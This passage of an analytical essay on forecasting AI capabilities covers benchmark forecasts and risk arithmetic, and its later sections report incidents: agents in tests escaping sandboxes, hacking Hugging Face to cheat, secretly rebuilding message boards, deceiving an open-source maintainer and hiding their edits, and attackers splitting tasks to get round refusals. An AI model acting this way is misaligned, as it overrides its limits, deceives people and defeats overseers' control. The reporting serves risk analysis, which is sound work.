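An older estimate got the growth rate right but the level too low. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports a doubling time of roughly 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025. Extending that trend to February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, gives a horizon of 18 minutes, about a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, since Peters gave models only one shot at each task. The 5-month doubling time was closer to later estimates than the doubling time AISI published five months after Peters.

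### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used their two-step method to forecast results for January 2026. At about the same time, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking the public for forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 participants' forecasts with the results.

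| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median in the survey | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The first two figures from Pimpale and colleagues are for the best agents anyone would build. They also forecast 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and 55% on Cybench for agents in their own plain scaffold, which allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The scores in the last column don't test those forecasts, because they come from whichever agent did best. The RE-Bench forecast has a similar problem. It rests on agents that METR had spent little effort improving, so part of the gap between 0.73 and 1.13 is an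 elicitation gap. (The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks.)

On the two benchmarks where the comparison is fair, the forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points, in opposite directions. That is somewhat worse than the typical error of 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past results, but some of those tests looked only two months ahead. They had also warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models that came before the first reasoning models.

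Their paper contains a clue to why the Cybench forecast in particular was too low. A better scaffold added 33 points to their forecast for SWE-Bench Verified but only 11 for Cybench, and they thought this was because few people had yet tried hard to get good scores on Cybench. Once people did try, the best score rose well past the forecast. The same could happen with any harmful skill that few people have worked on, because the best result so far is a poor guide to what a serious effort would achieve.

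The survey's participants made a similar mistake for different reasons. Based on explanations from some of them, Epoch AI thinks many ignored the existing trend because the puzzles seemed hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that would attract scrutiny. Both groups would have forecast more accurately by extending the trend.

The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was the clearest overestimate. Many participants reasoned that companies were competing on this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass 70%. Epoch AI considers these good arguments and is not sure why they failed. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since only 5% to 10% seem to be faulty and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, overestimated by more. It predicted a best score of 85% by the middle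 of that year, when the actual best was 74.5%.

The survey also asked participants for ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, so participants were slightly underconfident. For Cybench, 70% did. Participants did worst on the combined revenue of three AI companies, where only 58% of the ranges contained the true figure of $30.4 billion a year, nearly double the median forecast.

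### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. In January 2026 she forecast how long the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours because she thought progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

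By March, Cotra had abandoned the forecast in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. The model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

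Cotra's January forecast seems to have been too low. According to the report that Faisal cites, the best models of November could finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, METR's doubling time for models since 2023 would have been almost exactly right. At that rate, a five-hour horizon in November 2025 grows to a little over 40 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's mistake was to rely mostly on the slower trend since 2019.

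Her revised guess may turn out too high because it started from the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which was very uncertain and may itself have been too high. METR changed its tasks in November, so the comparison is rough. Participants in the 2025 survey similarly overreacted when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

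A panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, also expected the slower trend to continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

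The panel's answers are close to the 3.7 hours that METR's trend since 2019 predicts for the end of December. The trend since 2023 predicts 5.8 hours. The same panel was even more cautious about the longer run. The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview, even the slower trend reaches eight hours by about the start of 2027. The experts' forecasts therefore depend on a slowdown, though the experts may have had good reasons to expect one.

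### An exam and a laboratory trial

Forecasts about AI and biology have missed by large margins in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median answer as after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

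These experts also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The experts had expected AI to do so in the 2030s, but it already had.

A second survey tested whether forecasters could predict what people would achieve with AI's help. In a trial in summer 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted before they knew the result.

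| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages mean that about five people succeeded in one group and about four in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but at a true success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group should have succeeded, and even the superforecasters expected about 12.

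The two results are compatible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the trial, notes that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get expert advice out of a model and apply it. Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to answer hard virology questions, and then overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner in the lab.

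After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, the forecasters lowered their median forecast for the AI group to 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They may have overcorrected. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a rise of only four percentage points between 2026 and 2030 would imply that better models will remove few of the obstacles the novices met.

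### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its view of AI progress in both directions within a year. In its scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to 75% using data up to July. Benchmark scores, company valuations and the help that AI gave programmers were behind the predictions, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead.

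The result for time horizons depends on which version of their forecast we use. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Members of the group also overestimated progress on some benchmarks in the 2025 survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer's forecasts were worst on SWE-Bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo's and Thomas Larsen's were worst on RE-Bench, because they expected faster progress. But all three did well overall and predicted the rise in Cybench scores better than most.

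By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved it slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

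The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

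They changed their forecast mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the estimate at 1.9 times and adds METR's guess that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the recent increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

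If METR is right, people known for expecting very rapid progress had underestimated it. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the revision suggests. It concerns one company, and METR stressed how uncertain its figure of 80% was. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the overall speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would leave almost nothing that the model failed to predict. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. It will not be clear before the end of 2027 whether the new date is any better than the old ones.

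### Do the errors share a direction?

Sorting the forecasts by subject shows a clearer pattern than counting them all together.

| Subject | Progress was faster than forecast | About right | Progress was slower than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI's two trends; Cybench | Doubling time from Peters | – |
| Programming | Both forecasts of time horizons for 2026 | – | SWE-Bench Verified (three forecasts) |
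| AI research | Speed-up from AI, if METR is right | RE-Bench (survey median) | RE-Bench (some AI Futures staff) |
| Mathematics | – | FrontierMath (survey median) | – |
| Biology | Virology test | – | Laboratory trial |

The forecasts about hacking that missed were all too low, and AISI was also surprised by how soon a model got through Zero Energy. On SWE-Bench Verified, three sets of forecasters all guessed too high. This may be because SWE-Bench Verified was already popular with AI companies and scores were fairly close to the maximum, while hacking had received less attention and had more room to improve.

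A list like this could still overrepresent failed forecasts, because people write about surprises. Cotra published her retrospective ten months early because the forecast had already failed. If it had been on track in March, she would not have needed to write one then.

Timing adds a second bias. If somebody predicts a 24-hour horizon by December, a 30-hour result in June shows that the prediction was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over. So at any given time, underestimates make up too large a share of the known failures. This applies to the virology forecast and both forecasts for 2026. It works the other way for the AI Futures Project, whose November forecast can't be shown to be too early until 2028.

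The best protection against both biases is to fix the questions in advance and score the forecasts after the deadline. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was clearly too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one, and nearly right on two. But half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and people with that view are unlikely to underestimate AI as much as others do.

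A 2022 tournament had a broader mix of 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its questions now have answers. On the four about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%. The worst miss was on a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. The same people weren't cautious about technology in general. They were too optimistic about green technology, and expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. The AI questions also weren't picked afterwards for having surprising answers.

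Selection therefore explains only part of the pattern. In 2022 most forecasters underestimated AI. In 2025 well-informed enthusiasts were about right on average, and the most aggressive of them overestimated it. In 2026 nearly everyone seems to have underestimated it again.

The tournament also compared forecasters with a simple rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat the rule, and even the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. But it would also have helped with forecasting Cybench in 2025 and time horizons in 2026, though for time horizons the forecaster would have had to extend the recent trend instead of the long one.

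The 2026 misses by AISI, Cotra and the expert panel all involved the same few models, and Mythos Preview alone accounts for two of them. Like repeated runs in a faulty scaffold, they count as little more than one piece of evidence that forecasts are always too low. Forecasters who have since switched to the faster trend now share the assumption that it will continue, so their forecasts will all be too high if progress slows.

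## When does a capability in tests become a danger in the world?

A forecaster who knew exactly when agents would be able to break into a well-secured network still couldn't say how much harm would follow. The harm also depends on who has such an agent, whether and how often they use it to attack, who is defending the target, and how much damage a successful attack does.

### Six parts of a risk

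A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and against which defences. Within one threat model, the risk has six parts:

- capability;
- propensity, which here includes how many people would tell the agent to do the harmful thing;
- access, which covers both who can use the agent and which systems the agent can reach;
- the number of attempts;
- defences, from the filters on a hosted model to the security staff at the target;
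- severity, or how much harm one success does.

A simple formula connects them:

expected harm = N × p × S

N is the number of attempts, which grows with access and propensity; p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which depends on capability and defences; and S is the severity. Suppose 100,000 people can use a capable agent, one in 1,000 of them wants to carry out a particular attack, and each of those tries ten times. N is then 1,000. A capability test helps to estimate only p, and only for targets defended about as well as the one in the test. ChaosGPT had a harmful goal and an internet connection, but its chance of success was practically zero.

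If an agent has probability p of succeeding in each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who ran the same agent 100 times would probably miss the danger, because there is about a 90% chance that all 100 runs would fail.

How much the 63% chance matters depends on how severe the harm would be. Most companies can survive one stolen password, but nobody would accept the same chance of an engineered epidemic.

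### Correlated attempts and defenders who learn

The 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds assumes that the attempts are independent. Real attempts often fail for a shared reason, as test runs do when they use the same faulty scaffold. Suppose an attack depends on a weakness in one widely used program, and there is a 90% chance that the program's maker has fixed it. Every attempt fails if the weakness is fixed, and each has a 1% chance of success if it isn't. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds falls to 10%.

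Defenders also learn from the attacks they see. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and defenders learn enough from each attempt to make the next one 0.5% less likely to succeed. A thousand attempts then have an 18% chance of producing at least one success.

| Attempts | Independent | One shared weakness | Defenders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 18% |
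| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 18% |

If attempts all rely on the same weakness, or if defenders learn, attempts after the first thousand add almost nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds. But a shared weakness also makes successes cluster. If the program's maker has not fixed it, about ten of 1,000 attempts will succeed, even though the average over the fixed and unfixed cases is still one.

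Attackers can learn too. If each failure leaves something useful for the next attempt, p rises with each attempt, and the formula for independent attempts underestimates the chance of success. In two of the 2026 incidents, agents built on one another's work.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

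Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to a break-in and deciding which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes checking the results.

Claude often overstated what it had found, reported login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. METR's agents also invented results in 2023, but nobody was there to correct them. The spies had people checking Claude's work, so its errors slowed the campaign but did not end it.

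Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified and warned the affected organisations. Anthropic does not explain why most of the targets escaped. Claude's errors, the targets' own defences and the bans could all have contributed, and a forecaster would draw a different conclusion from each.

The people running the campaign supplied the propensity to attack. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. The campaign therefore shows that a determined group could get around Claude's training to refuse, but it provides very little evidence about whether Claude would attack someone unprompted.

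The campaign shows how much people can get out of a model with a short time horizon. It came before Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 80% horizon on hacking tasks AISI measured at only 16 minutes. The group's own software kept track of the operation and gave Claude one small job at a time, so the model never had to complete a long attack by itself.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real organisations although nobody had told them to. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a difficult hacking test on several models, with weaker safeguards than in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

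OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found weaknesses in its systems that let them go online and leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

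The agents broke in to cheat, but the intrusion did not raise their scores. Most of them already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. By then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week. OpenAI had already interrupted the agents once without knowing it, in early July, when it rebuilt the system that held their messages to fix an outage and some security problems. The agents soon set up a new message board by another method. The defenders did not learn from earlier attempts. One team had noticed some of the behavior in late May, but the people who led the July repair didn't know how significant it was.

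The agents' propensity depended heavily on their situation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. In the formula, this has the same effect as cutting the number of attempts by a factor of 100, with no change in capability. But if a company runs a product 100 times as often as the test, the number of attempts returns to its original level.

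Agents also influenced one another. Some read the message board and refused to take part. One agent paused because it doubted an action was allowed, then went ahead when another posted "GO".

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that Cotra considers relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look just as hard for gaps. On her view, the same tendency to look for gaps becomes more dangerous as capability rises, which seems right as long as defences don't improve equally fast.

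### Anthropic's six runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500.

These agents reached the internet without breaking out of anything, because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the test machines connected by mistake. Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no connection. Four of the six runs came from a single test, in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The attempts were therefore correlated, since one unlucky choice of name accounts for most of them.

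Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once they had reason to think that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. It obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real computers ran the software.
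- An unreleased research model realised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7's behavior is the clearest evidence about propensity, because a belief that the target was fake can't explain it. In two of its runs, though, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

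Very little stopped these attacks. The public site's automatic checks removed the harmful software after about an hour, and one model stopped itself. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The harm probably stayed small because the agents were looking only for the answer to a puzzle, and a criminal with the same access would have wanted more.

### AISI's 122 runs

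AISI's incident, which came to light on 28 July, involved a much higher rate of misbehavior than Anthropic's. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained at least one, as did one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. The rate was 21% of Mythos 5's runs here and one run in 23,500 at Anthropic, so a figure for a model's propensity to misbehave means little without a description of the test.

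Even the 21% does not describe independent decisions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents also found and used accounts and instructions that another agent had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

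A mistake in AISI's instructions explains some of the behavior, because it led agents in several runs to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

Experts disagree about what such cases show. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents harmful goals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes, although the developers have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent it. (Meta has disclosed a similar case, in which a model exploited a weakness at another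 company after a testing error put it online.)

Given Mitchell's point, the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, such as booking a flight, because every one of these agents had been told to hack something. Hobbhahn's point makes it unlikely that one company's training is the cause. The evidence about capability is clearer, since agents broke into real organisations that had not prepared their systems for a test.

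### Does success in a test carry over?

Like Zero Energy, AISI's other ranges have no active defenders and don't penalise an agent for setting off alarms, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes. Anthropic's incidents suggest that some real networks have nobody watching them either.

In biology, success in tests has been much harder to turn into success in the real world. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI models made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks, compared with the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off, so the filters can't explain the result.

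*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports signs of a small benefit. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't rule out that they double a novice's chance of success.

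The participants' records suggest that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required more analysis, and that novices couldn't tell the materials were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices gain far more when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This difference between the two studies fits the idea that hands-on work is the main obstacle, though their tasks and participants also differed.

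Hacking needs no hands-on work, and the reassurance from a similar study of it lasted less than a year. RAND, an American research institute, found that the best chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference to how well people did on hacking challenges. Even people with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process froze.

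Better models were only part of the change between RAND's two studies. In the first, a person had to understand and carry out the chatbot's advice, while in the second the agent did the work itself. The biology trial resembles the first study, and no software agent can take over the pipetting, so its result should hold for longer than RAND's did. However, the models tested are now well over a year old.

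The challenges in RAND's second study were passive targets, and defenders can use AI too, so the study doesn't show that a novice could now break into a well-defended company. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, though these are more expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The team also saw one model save time and money by using what a different model had left behind on a target, so an attack that fails halfway can still help the next attacker.

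### How long does a failure by open models reassure?

Open-weight models keep improving, so access to dangerous capabilities can widen even if the best models stay the same. If today's open-weight models fail at a harmful task that closed models can do, that failure is reassuring only until the open-weight models catch up.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to make a similar comparison for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research also estimated the lag.

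| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on separate hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap has narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's newer estimate is at the top of AISI's range, so it isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing. Open models also seem relatively weak at hacking. On general ability, they trailed by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

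We can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate when a failure will stop being reassuring. Claude Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, we would expect the first open-weight model of similar ability between August and November. For Zero Energy, which OpenAI's Astra models solved this autumn, we would expect one in the first half of 2027. If no closed model can yet do a task, we also have to add the expected wait until one can. For the 32-hour task in the earlier example, that wait is 21 months, so an open-weight model would take 25 to 28. None of these lags apply if someone steals a closed model's weights.

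These dates are rough. AISI warns that its July results don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview brought. A result for one open model can also go out of date quickly. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

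Three weeks later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models on a test of finding known security flaws. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, but soon anyone could download the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and say GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the kind that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

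Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI repeated the request.

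So far, harm has not followed from capability as directly as some people feared. By early October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open in April. A wave of serious security flaws in popular software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but is more nervous about it.

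A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) is only one step in an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for Firefox for about $1,000 of computing, after Mozilla had published a fix but before users received it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a harmful website. Mozilla could also reduce the danger by delivering fixes faster, without anyone changing the model.

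Lambert's first conclusion shows the risk of judging from a quiet month, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not know about an intrusion or may keep it secret. But the number of disclosed flaws is an ambiguous measure of harm, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. One sign of real use came in August, when Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

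### Could agents escape human control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real systems and resisting shutdown.

Agents have since shown limited forms of most of these abilities. OpenAI's agents pursued a shared project for days and restored their means of communication after the company removed it. The agent in AISI's test disguised its earlier actions. Agents from at least three companies got into real systems. METR concluded this spring that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

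Resisting shutdown is the main exception. None of the three organisations reported an agent that did this, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The agents also depended on their developers' computers. They were trying to pass tests and showed no sign of planning to gain lasting power.

OpenAI calls its own case a "warning shot" and says today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Losing track of some agents for a week is far less severe than humanity losing control for good, so the February judgement may still be right. But that judgement came before Mythos Preview, the summer's incidents and the Astra models, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on it to describe December's systems.

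## How should forecasters and developers respond to a failure?

Developers must decide whether to release a model that has just failed a test of a dangerous capability, and companies must decide how much to spend on defending themselves against the next model, using judgements that may be out of date within months. Both can misread a failed attempt in two opposite ways.

### Complacency and alarm

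It is complacent to conclude from an agent's failure that agents can't do a task and won't be able to soon. The first conclusion requires evidence that a capable model would have passed the same test, and an estimate of the elicitation gap. The second also requires a trend in agents' performance. People who forecast low hacking scores in the 2025 survey because the puzzles looked hard did not consider the trend.

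Alarm is the mistake of assuming that an agent that tried to cause harm will soon succeed. An attempt may show that the agent is inclined to cause harm, or only that a user told it to. It doesn't show how close the agent came to succeeding or how good the defences were. The forum user who wanted OpenAI to shut down ChaosGPT immediately made this mistake.

Complacency leads companies to start securing their networks late. If a company needs a year to secure its network and agents will be able to break in after nine months, starting today leaves it exposed for three months. Waiting for the first successful attack leaves it exposed for a year.

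Raising an alarm costs money immediately, and false alarms make later warnings less credible. If one failed attempt in 20 leads to a success within a year, someone who raises the alarm after every failure will be wrong 19 times out of 20. People who keep count could reasonably give the next warning a 5% chance of being right. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) predicts that when a test reveals a danger, some people will argue that the science of testing is too young to justify stopping. A record of false alarms would strengthen that argument.

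A warning with a 5% chance of being right can still be worth acting on. If p is the probability that the harm will happen, L is the loss that a precaution would prevent and C is its cost, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss is worth taking if p is above 1%, but a $50 million precaution against the same loss is worth taking only if p is above 50%. Rerunning a test or repairing a known weakness therefore makes sense after almost any serious failure, but withdrawing a product requires a much higher probability of harm. It also helps if people who give warnings attach a probability, because a 5% warning isn't shown to be wrong when the harm doesn't happen.

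### Can easier abilities give early warning?

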